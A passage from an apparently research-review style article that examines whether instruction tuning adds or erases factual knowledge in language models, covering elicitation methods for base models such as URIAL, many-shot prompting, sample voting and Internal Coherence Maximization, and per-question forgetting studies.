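so it can add at most about 435 answers. If 3,704 of the bits go on the script, that leaves room for 65.

The 4,358-bit program is tiny compared with what a model can store. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimates that models can hold 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts their total capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Even at the lower figure, a 32-billion-parameter model could store 6.4 billion answers at 10 bits each. So the program can't have supplied Olmo3-32B with a large body of missing facts.

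Experiments with invented facts give similar figures. Tan and colleagues hid made-up codes in the training data of a small Qwen model, so the model could reproduce them only by storing them. A random two-digit code contains 6.6 bits of information. After supervised fine-tuning on data in which a code appeared four times, the adapter had stored 5.4 of those bits on average. Eight-digit numbers contain 26.4 bits and took more repetition to store. The adapter stored 4.5 bits after one appearance and 23.8 after sixteen.

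Reinforcement learning on the same data stored none of the codes. It rewards the model only for answers the model produces, and the model almost never guessed a code correctly. This suggests that reinforcement learning is particularly unlikely to add arbitrary facts, though Tan and colleagues tested only one small model and a simple right-or-wrong reward.

You can give a model new facts by writing them into its prompt, but the prompt's length limits how many unrelated facts you can add. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of separate question-and-answer pairs a model can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

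This is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' success in teaching Llama 3 8B about recent news, because a hundred facts don't contain much information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't discuss that experiment. After fine-tuning on the 100 events, the base model got 57 more of the direct questions right. At 10 bits each, that is 570 bits. The true number could be lower, because a model that has narrowed the most streamed artist of 2023 down to 32 famous singers needs only 5 more bits to identify Miley Cyrus.

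The limit also applies only to short programs. Olmo 3's actual post-training used about 45 billion tokens, which could contain a very large number of new facts. The 4,358-bit result shows that the model could do well at school maths without them, but not whether post-training added any.

Not every way of counting bits would detect added facts. Donoway and colleagues propose a different measure, which they call excess description length:

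EDL = MDL − n · L_test.

MDL is the number of bits needed to encode n training answers while the model learns from them one after another, and L_test is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new answer. EDL therefore measures how much the model learned that helps with new cases. It provably averages zero for random answers, because memorising them doesn't help predict the next one. Unrelated facts should give a similar result, since learning where Oasis first played doesn't help a model work out when a museum was founded. EDL may be a good measure of whether tuning taught a skill, but it could stay near zero even if the model memorised thousands of facts.

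### Why a short program can still lose facts

Removing facts from a model takes hardly any bits, although adding them takes many. One line of code could reduce a model's factual recall to nothing by setting all its weights to zero. A prompt of a few words could do the same by making it answer "I don't know" to everything.

Task complexity doesn't measure such losses, because the score covers only the task being tested. If a program fine-tunes Olmo 3 on maths problems and the model can no longer name the Boardwalk, that loss changes neither the model's GSM8K score nor the length of the program. The evidence that a little information is enough to adapt a model is therefore compatible with tuning that loses many facts or none.

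To look for losses with this method, you would have to make factual recall the task. You would give the base model and its tuned version the same quiz, F, and compare C(F_δ | θ_base) with C(F_δ | θ_tuned). If reaching the same score takes a longer program with the tuned model, tuning has made some of the answers harder to get.

The length of that program could also help show whether the facts are still there. Suppose the tuned model misses 1,000 answers that its base model gave, and each carries 10 bits of information, or 10,000 bits in total. If a 4,000-bit program recovers all the answers, at least 6,000 bits must have survived in the tuned weights. If only programs longer than 10,000 bits work, the facts may be gone, or the testers may not have found the right prompt.

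## How do you get facts out of a base model?

To get a fact out of a base model, you write a text in which that fact should come next. The simplest way is to leave a sentence unfinished. The most laborious methods sample hundreds of answers to each question or retrain the model on its own judgements.

### Completion templates

A completion template is a reusable completion prompt, such as "[band] played their first gig at". It works because the training data contains many sentences like this, and a venue's name usually comes next.

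Tiny changes to a prompt can spoil the result. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues show that a Llama base model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but continues it with "1300KM from Spain" if there is a space after "is". Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the start of the following word, so a separate space in the training text usually came before a number.

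When Khalil and Mourad compared models' knowledge of areas, they tried several wordings, including "The area of X is" and "X covers an area of", and reported each model's best score. They picked the best wording using the same 100 questions they scored, so the figures, including the 88% for the base version of Gemma 3 27B, are slightly too high.

A template on its own also allows continuations that answer a different question. "Oasis played their first gig at" could naturally continue with "short notice".

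### Solved examples, including some with no answer

Khalil and Mourad developed their prompts for a 2026 competition. Entrants received a subject and a relation, such as Albert Einstein and city of death, and had to return every correct answer using a model of at most 32 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it or looking anything up. Nearly 20% of the questions had no correct answer, for instance because the person was still alive. A shortened prompt in their format looks like this:

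```
City where Albert Einstein died (or none if alive as of 1 July 2026): Princeton
City where Barack Obama died (or none if alive as of 1 July 2026): none
City where Ada Lovelace died (or none if alive as of 1 July 2026):
```

The real prompts for this relation had twelve solved examples. The Einstein line shows that the answer should be just a city, without a hospital, date or cause of death. The Obama line shows that "none" is a possible answer. If every example ended in a city, the most natural continuation would be another city, even for someone who is alive. For relations where the answer could be empty, about a third of the examples ended in "none".

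Areas and seating capacities always have an answer, so those prompts needed no such lines. Khalil and Mourad instead took one example from each fifth of the range of values in the training data, because a prompt that listed only small lakes would push the model towards small numbers.

### URIAL, one prompt for any request

These prompts need a new template for every type of question. URIAL, the fixed prompt that Lin and colleagues used to get assistant-like answers from base models, works for any request.

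The URIAL prompt starts by describing a conversation with a helpful, polite and honest assistant, then gives three example requests with replies. One request asks for common types of renewable energy. The reply restates the question in a friendly way, explains each source in a numbered list and closes with a summary, where a plain reply would only list the sources. Another request asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the reply explains what is wrong with this and suggests better ways to deal with the friend. You add your own question, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", as the fourth request and let the model write the reply. The fixed part of the prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

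After three helpful replies, the document will most likely continue with a fourth. The style of the examples matters a lot. Lin and colleagues had OpenAI models grade responses from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for the tuned version. The grade for factual accuracy rose from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL. The examples didn't contain the answers, so any extra facts must have come from the model. But the URIAL responses were also more than twice as long and better presented, which may have influenced the graders.

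URIAL even beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, and this advantage mostly disappeared. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a reply and a follow-up reply out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs, five of which appear below.

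| Model | Base with URIAL: first reply | Follow-up | Tuned: first reply | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The base models did especially badly on follow-ups, probably because every example in URIAL contains only one reply. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two replies each, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

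They also found that some of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues had always chosen the most probable token, with a penalty for repeating earlier ones. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The description of the assistant at the start of the prompt made no clear difference.

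These models are old now, and MT-Bench measures how well a model handles requests, not how many facts it can recall. A base model that loses track of a conversation by the second question may still be the better source of facts when answering the first.

### Many-shot prompts

A many-shot prompt is a few-shot prompt with dozens, hundreds or thousands of solved examples. You could continue the list of lakes and their areas for twenty pages before getting to Vygozero. The extra examples clearly help with tasks such as translation and classification.

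When a base model is used as an assistant, adding more examples to the prompt soon stops helping. Zhao and colleagues added up to about 50 examples for Mistral 7B and more than 200 for Llama 3.1 8B, and first-reply scores levelled off after 10 to 30. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more. Searching 100 candidates for the best fourth example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27.

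Later tests found that too many examples can hurt performance. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), four small base models improved and then got worse as the number of examples grew, with a sharp drop beyond 900. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 76% to 73% when the number of examples rose from 256 to 512. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that even GPT-4.1, a much stronger tuned model, gained nothing from hundreds of examples on academic benchmarks and made more formatting errors.

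Many-shot prompts shouldn't help much with unrelated facts, since the area of Lake Victoria gives no clue to the area of Vygozero. The results in *AdapShot* fit this. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 23% on TriviaQA, even with 1,024 examples. The same model scored about 65% on OpenBookQA, where it only had to recognise the right option.

### Ask many times and keep what repeats

Even when the prompt makes the task clear, the model can give a different answer each time. Khalil and Mourad ran each prompt 64 to 256 times and looked for answers that came up repeatedly. They cut each answer off at the first line break, because a base model will otherwise continue to the next line of the list. They also kept the sampling fairly random, because at very low randomness the 64 answers were almost identical and voting on them was pointless.

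For numerical answers, they counted how many samples lay within 5% of each sampled number, took the largest group and returned its median. Suppose five samples of a lake's area are 530, 536, 541, 690 and 700 square kilometres. No number appears twice, so an ordinary vote would be a five-way tie. But 530 and 541 both lie within 5% of 536, which makes a group of three, while 690 and 700 make a group of two. The system answers 536, the median of the larger group. The average of all five samples would be 599, which falls between the two groups and matches neither.

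For names, they measured the support for each answer a:

s(a) = (samples that include a) / (all samples).

The system returns every answer whose support reaches a threshold, and returns nothing if no answer does. Khalil and Mourad fitted a separate threshold for each relation, choosing the one that scored best on training questions with known answers. The threshold for city of death was 40%. If 50 of 128 samples name London, its support is 39%, so the system returns nothing, even if no other city came up more than twice.

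Abstaining can be worthwhile because of how the competition scored answers. Returning nothing scored 1 if there was no correct answer, while naming a city for a living person scored 0. For other questions, the score was

2T / (S + G),

where S is the number of answers given, G is the number of correct answers in the reference list and T is the number of matches. Naming four of a country's five neighbours plus one wrong country would score 8/10.

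Voting measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. It might name the same city of death in every sample for a person who is still alive. To catch this, Khalil and Mourad first had the model complete "As of 1 July 2026, [name] is" 16 times, after ten examples split evenly between "alive" and "dead". If all 16 completions were "alive", the system returned no city. The check relies on people writing much more often about whether someone is alive than about where they died. It raised the score for city of death by 0.030.

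For award winners they had the opposite problem, since a genuine winner might appear in only 3 of 64 samples. They broke their own rule against asking questions by taking rare names and asking the model a yes-or-no question about each one eight times. They restored a name if at least six answers were "yes", which raised the award score by 0.027.

The overall score rose from 0.622 with 8 samples per question to 0.629 with 24 and 0.660 with 64. The 64-sample run also used the final wording of the stock-exchange prompt, so more sampling may not explain all of that gain. The complete system reached 0.684, against 0.296 for the organisers' baseline, which never abstained. Results varied a lot between relations:

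| Relation | Solved examples in the prompt | Samples per question | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring countries | 12 | 128 | 0.958 |
| Stock exchanges | 12 | 256 | 0.872 |
| Area | 5 | 64 | 0.820 |
| City of death | 12 | 128 | 0.570 |
| Award winners | 4 | 64 | 0.338 |
| Seating capacity | 5 | 64 | 0.316 |

The same voting procedure gave very different scores for areas and seating capacities. Voting can only select from the numbers the model produces, and doubling the samples to 128 didn't help with either quantity.

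The final system used fairly little compute, processing about 950 questions in 21 minutes on two high-end GPUs. The preparation is the bigger obstacle. Khalil and Mourad needed 477 training questions with known answers, had to refit the thresholds whenever they changed the number of samples or examples, and designed two extra checks by hand, each for a single relation. Someone with one question about Oasis has none of this and would have to judge by eye how many mentions of the Boardwalk are enough.

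### Letting the model write its own labels

Correct examples for these prompts are easy to find, since anyone can look up where Einstein died. For harder questions, there may be no reliable answers to put in the prompt. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) proposes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which fine-tunes a base model on labels the model itself produced.

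In ICM, the model judges claims it is given. One prompt contains a question about which cities get less rainfall than Boston, the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles do, and the words "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". ICM therefore relies on the model recognising a correct answer, and it can't produce a name that nobody has suggested.

The method searches for a set of labels, D, with a high score on

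U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

To get P(D), you hide each label in turn, show the model all the other labelled claims, and add up the log probabilities it gives to the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that are both marked true. The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labelling all four true would be contradictory. Labelling only the claims in favour of honesty and correct code true avoids this, and each label helps to predict the rest. The opposite labelling is equally consistent, but the model gives it a lower probability because it doesn't fit what the model has learned about harmlessness.

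The search goes as follows:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable after seeing the claims labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the best.
4. Accept the result if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, accept it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
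5. Repeat, sometimes returning to earlier claims, and then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels.

The search occasionally accepts a worse score, which lets it recover from early mistakes. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

Llama 3.1 70B judged 90.9% of TruthfulQA claims correctly after tuning on its own labels and 92.0% after tuning on the correct labels. The 8B model scored 77.0% at checking maths solutions with its own labels and 78.1% with the correct ones. ICM reached 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, compared with 65.5% for tuning on human labels. Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human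 labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods come close. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. The model apparently gained a lot from seeing what the task looked like, even when the answers were wrong. They then had the model label claims in rounds, using the labels from each round as examples for the next and removing contradictions after each round. This recovered 83–100% of the gap.

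They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished. Without the correct labels, you wouldn't know to stop at the peak. The method is also slow, because it checks each new label against all the previous ones. Labelling 256 claims with a 70B model took hours on four GPUs.

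Wen and colleagues' consistency rule also weakens the TruthfulQA result, because it leaks some of the correct labels into a method that is supposed to work without any. The rule forced all answers with the same correct label to receive the same label from the model. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, a model that rejects London must also reject Rome and Moscow, whatever it knows about them.

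### Why coherent answers are often correct

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the explanation is that the missing supervision comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a list of answers a₁, …, aₙ as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole list:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

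This is the code length from the previous section with the sign reversed, so the most coherent list takes the fewest bits to describe. ICM's P(D) is similar, but the model predicts each label from all the others, including later ones.

Their toy example is about which sauces people have with burgers and fries. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise with both, and the rest are split evenly among four other combinations, at 17.5% each. Mustard is then tied with "other" as the most popular choice for burgers, at 35%, as is ketchup for fries. If you guess each sauce separately, you might pick mustard and ketchup, which is right for only 17.5% of people, but if you guess the two together, you pick mayonnaise for both and are right for 30%.

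They then prove a bound on how misleading a coherent set of answers can be. If L = −χ is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, and you know the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions, then the accuracy on those questions differs from the accuracy on all of them by at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For illustration, take N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Answers that need 100 bits could have a gap of up to 32 percentage points, while answers that need 20 bits could have a gap of at most 15. Qiu and colleagues also prove that one guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the true answers. In practice, that points to a pretrained model.

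This doesn't prove that ICM works. The bound requires some labelled answers, and extending it to the case with none rests on a conjecture that pretraining data serves as the labels. Qiu and colleagues also point out that the method with the best guaranteed minimum may not perform best in practice.

The theory suggests that coherence should fail when the model learned so little about the topic that true answers look no more probable than false ones, or when a large batch of unlabelled questions comes from a niche that pretraining barely covered. Pushing too hard for coherence can also lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a small tuned Llama model repeatedly redo its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy started at 24.9%, averaged 45.9% in the best round, typically around the twentieth, and fell to 35.6% after 40 rounds.

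This also suggests that making a model's answers more coherent can do little for isolated facts. If the model can't already tell the Boardwalk from other clubs, coherence won't help it do so.

### When the model latches on to something else

In ICM, only the wording of the prompt indicates which concept the labels should follow. Wen and colleagues showed the problem by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When asked only which poem was better, the model predicted this person's choices no better than chance.

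It is more worrying when another pattern is easier to find than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave base models political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. In another test, saying in the prompt that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, also lowered accuracy. They used the repeated-labelling method instead of ICM because it took less compute and was about as accurate.

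None of the methods reliably handled questions that have no factual answer either. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, hoping that the methods would assign high confidence to the maths and low confidence to the politics. Khalil and Mourad could set a threshold for abstaining because they had labelled examples in which the right answer was "none", and such a threshold can't be fitted without labels.

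## Do scores on standard knowledge tests fall after instruction tuning?

Most instruction-tuned models score about as well as their base models on standard knowledge tests, and clearly better on maths. But even when the average stays steady, a tuned model may miss many questions that its base model got right and make up for them on others. The tests also rarely provide a fair comparison between the two models.

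### The alignment tax

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 in 2022, the model did worse than GPT-3 after RLHF on several public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax", because the model had lost some other abilities as it was made more helpful. OpenAI then mixed pretraining into RLHF, so that some updates pushed the model towards responses with high rewards and others trained it to predict text from the pretraining data. This greatly reduced the losses without making the responses less popular with raters, but some losses remained.

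In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023; not the URIAL group) measured how the tax changed during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on chat logs and then applied RLHF in rounds. In each round, the model wrote several responses to every prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the response that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell too, so the size of the tax depends partly on when the developer stops training.

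This is weak evidence of forgotten facts, because the passage in a reading comprehension test contains the answer, so a model can fail without having lost any knowledge. Lin and colleagues also measured the losses relative to a model they had already fine-tuned on chats, not the base model, so their results leave out any losses from that first stage. Ghosh and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge is more direct evidence.

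Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's remedy as well. Even when they mixed in four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, it covered only about 0.01% of what the model had originally read. A much simpler method beat it on two of three benchmarks. They averaged the weights from before RLHF, θ₀, with the weights from after it, θ:

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ,

where α is between 0 and 1. A small α keeps more of the old abilities and a large α keeps more of the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the weights. None of the methods removed the tax for free.

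### GPT-4's exams

A year after InstructGPT, OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and its RLHF version. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Scores on individual exams differed by as much as 13 points in either direction.

| Exam | Questions | Base | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
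| AMC 12 (school maths competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP US History | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| AP World History | 55 | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Advanced Sommelier (wine theory) | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the large score changes are on short exams. In microeconomics, the drop is four fewer correct answers, and a second run might have produced a different score because the model wrote a randomly sampled explanation before choosing each answer.

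The longer exams are more informative, and several of them are mostly about facts. The RLHF version got about 34 fewer questions right on the medical exam and about 23 more on the three sommelier exams combined. The published average gives a 25-question maths contest the same weight as the 1,080-question medical exam, but weighting by length barely changes the result. The percentages imply that the two versions' totals differ by fewer than ten correct answers out of roughly 3,300 questions.

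So RLHF didn't much reduce GPT-4's overall ability to pick the right option. But OpenAI published only total scores. The RLHF version might have missed almost exactly the same questions as the base model, or it might have missed 300 that the base model got right and got right 300 that the base model missed. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two models' answers to each question.

### Counting the answers that change

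In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting question by question for almost 30 combinations of model and training. They point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, although the two cancel out in a benchmark average.

They record whether the model answered each of N questions correctly before and after training, and define

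F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N,

BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N.

F stands for forgetting and BT for "backward transfer", the machine-learning term for the effect of new training on older tasks. Both include lucky guesses. Two models with no knowledge that guess at random on every yes-or-no question would show 25% forgetting, because the first would be right and the second wrong a quarter of the time.

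To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from k options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy a guesses correctly on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. They estimate the forgetting due to chance as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

which is the share of lucky guesses before training times the share of wrong answers after it. The corrected figure is

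F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0).

The correction for backward transfer works in the same way and subtracts the same amount.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, getting 80 right before tuning and 70 right after. It keeps 64 correct answers, loses 16, gains 6 and gets 14 wrong both times. Comparing the two scores shows a drop of 10 points. Chance accounts for an estimated 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02 of the questions, or 2 in each direction. Subtracting these leaves 14% forgetting and 4% backward transfer. The difference is still 10 points, because the correction takes the same amount off both.

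The paper's example doesn't match its formula. In the example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%. The paper gives the corrected figure as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%. The same mismatch appears in Harmon and colleagues' 2025 preprint. It looks like a mistake in the example and doesn't by itself cast doubt on the measurements.

The formula could still overstate forgetting, because it treats a question the model first answered correctly by luck as no more likely than any other to be answered wrongly later. In an example that isn't in the paper, training changes nothing, and the model scores 80% both times, guessing afresh wherever it doesn't know the answer. It would guess correctly on about 6.7 of every 100 questions the first time, then get three quarters of those, or 5, wrong the second time. The formula would subtract only 1.3 and report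 3.7% forgetting when there was none.

Real models seem to guess more consistently than that. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model made by giving the reasoning model QwQ-32B some further reinforcement learning, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Harmon and colleagues think this training left the model largely unchanged. If so, these figures roughly indicate the noise for a strong model. They found the same overall pattern with a stricter measure that counts only questions on which pairs of repeated runs agreed.

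### What the models lost and gained

To study instruction tuning, Harmon and colleagues compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, four sizes of Qwen2.5's coding version, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 100 sub-benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, sorted into nine groups. They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

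Tuning changed between 6.7% and 13.0% of all answers from right to wrong, and between 7.4% and 11.4% from wrong to right. The tuned model scored 0.6 to 2.8 points higher than its base model in all five general-purpose pairs and 0.3 to 5.6 points lower in all four coding pairs. Comparing only total scores would therefore have shown little change in most pairs, even though 15–22% of answers had switched between right and wrong.

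| Group | Qwen2.5 32B: lost | Gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culture | 15.2% | 3.0% | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 15.3% | 7.7% | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Language | 8.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Liberal arts | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Science and technology | 4.4% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Common sense | 3.7% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Logic | 4.6% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 17.0% |
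| Maths, multiple-choice | 4.5% | 15.9% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| Maths, written answers | 3.9% | 18.6% | 1.6% | 11.8% |

The biggest gains were in maths and the biggest losses in the groups called culture and knowledge. These group names are misleading, and they make the losses look like stronger evidence that tuning erodes facts than they are. "Culture" consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. In one, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in the other it picks a film similar to several films on a list. "Knowledge" includes two sets of general-knowledge questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories.

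Two other groups, liberal arts (history, geography, law and world religions) and science and technology (medicine, biology and astronomy), contain most of what people would ordinarily call factual knowledge. The general-purpose models lost between 4% and 9% of answers in these groups. They gained about as many as they lost in liberal arts, and more than they lost in science and technology. By this measure, tuning does little damage to a model's ability to recognize textbook facts.

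Larger models forgot less overall. Forgetting fell from 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter version, and from 13.0% to 8.4% in the coding models. This didn't hold for the knowledge group in the general-purpose models, where the smallest lost 6.8%, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 23.4% and the largest lost 15.3%.

### Other kinds of post-training

Training a base model to reason before it answers led to similar losses and larger gains. QwQ-32B, which started from the same base model as Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, lost 5.4% of answers and gained 10.3%. On maths problems with written answers, it gained 54.8%.

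How much a model forgets seems to depend heavily on the breadth of its training data. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on maths or code. An extreme case was OpenMath2, a Llama model trained on maths solutions, which lost 28.8% of answers and gained 4.2%. Instruction-tuned models that were then trained on a small amount of reasoning data forgot little. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1 lost 3.9% and gained 6.2%.

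One comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning found no systematic difference in forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing*, which tested both methods on Llama and Qwen models, found that reinforcement learning consistently led to less forgetting, with equal or better performance on the new task. The paper links this to on-policy data, which are responses the model itself wrote. These responses are already fairly probable for the model, so learning from them may require smaller changes.

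The direct comparison is better evidence about the methods themselves, because Harmon and colleagues compared finished models from different developers, which also differed in their starting points, subjects and amounts of data. Those differences could easily hide a moderate advantage for reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues' result is still useful to someone choosing between released models, since knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning apparently doesn't help much in predicting how much it has forgotten.

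*CapTrack* (2026), which tested models of up to 80 billion parameters, found that instruction fine-tuning changed the models most, while preference training changed them less and sometimes recovered part of what they had lost. This is more encouraging than the steady decline that Lin and colleagues saw during RLHF. But *CapTrack* also counts changes in robustness and default behaviour as forgetting, and some of the largest changes it found were of these kinds. A model could therefore change a lot by this measure without losing many facts.

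Weight averaging has also had mixed results. Harmon and colleagues found that it slightly improved OpenThinker 7B, a reasoning model whose weights differed by only 1.8% from those it started with. OpenThinker3's weights had changed by about 20%, and when they were averaged with its starting weights, the merged model often repeated words or phrases without giving an answer. Averaging probably works only when the two sets of weights are still close after training.

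### Statistics about populations

The same broad result holds for knowledge of population statistics. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* tests whether models know, for example, what share of Americans of a given age and education smoke or own their home. It compares a model's probabilities with survey data and scores the match from 0 (no better than an uninformed guess) to 100 (perfect).

On average across 94 of these tasks, the tuned versions of five models (Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Llama 3) matched or beat their base models. Tuning raised scores on a number of tasks from zero to a positive value and less often lowered them, mainly in the DeepSeek and Gemma pairs.

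This is weak evidence that tuning preserves knowledge, because the base models had little of it to begin with. The best open model averaged only 17 out of 100 on these tasks when scored on the probabilities it gave each answer option. In a separate test on 63 of the tasks, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46, higher than any model. Scores also can't go below zero, so the benchmark can't show a decline on tasks where the base model already scores zero.

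### Base and tuned models rarely take the same test

Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few-shot prompt to show them the format. They gave tuned models no examples, but used the chat template and told them to reason step by step and end with a line such as "Answer: B". Using a prompt that suits each model is sensible for measuring how well each can do, but it makes the difference between their scores much harder to interpret.

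On MMLU, the base models had to answer without any reasoning, while the tuned models could work through each question first. This difference probably explains part of the gain in maths and science, but it could also hide losses in factual recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning first helps models recall facts they would otherwise miss. A tuned model that had become worse at direct recall might therefore compensate by reasoning and get the same MMLU score.

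The mismatch may have exaggerated the losses on the "culture" tasks. What counts as a plausible sentence about sport, or a similar film, is a matter of convention. The base models saw solved examples that showed the conventions, while the tuned models had to infer them from the question. A comparison within the study supports this explanation. Alibaba turned the base version of Qwen2.5 7B into a coding base model with so much extra pretraining that the change in the weights was 87% as large as the original weights. Both models got few-shot prompts, and the coding model lost 10.9% of culture answers and gained 10.0%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, tested without examples, lost 16.5% and gained only 5.2%.

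The prompt can't fully explain the losses, because some models lost many answers on culture questions even when both versions received the chat prompt. A Qwen model trained further on code reasoning lost 21.8% and gained 5.1%. But the prompt could explain much of the loss from ordinary instruction tuning.

Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the test has only failed to elicit it. Similarly, they attribute many of the gains to tuned models following instructions better rather than to new knowledge. When they tested coding base models with the chat prompt instead of solved examples, the models appeared to forget far more, and they concluded that much of this forgetting was spurious.

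Extracting the answer from a model's output causes further problems. A program usually searches for the chosen letter, and it may miss a correct answer because of an asterisk, a lowercase letter or a trailing space. The researchers also had to set markers to stop base models from writing past the answer. Some coding models stored the right answer in a variable and printed it with a line of Python. Others gave a number when the test required the letter beside it.

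To reduce these errors, the researchers had another language model read the responses and extract the answers. The overall trends stayed the same, but the worst outlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, improved. It had apparently lost more than a fifth of its base model's answers. On inspection, much of that loss came from the model ignoring the requested format, and it sometimes produced random text in several languages. These failures matter to users, but they don't mean the model has forgotten the facts.

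Reading off the probability of each option avoids the extraction problem but creates another. A tuned model may tend to explain its answer before giving it, so the first token of its response might be weak evidence of which option it would eventually choose.

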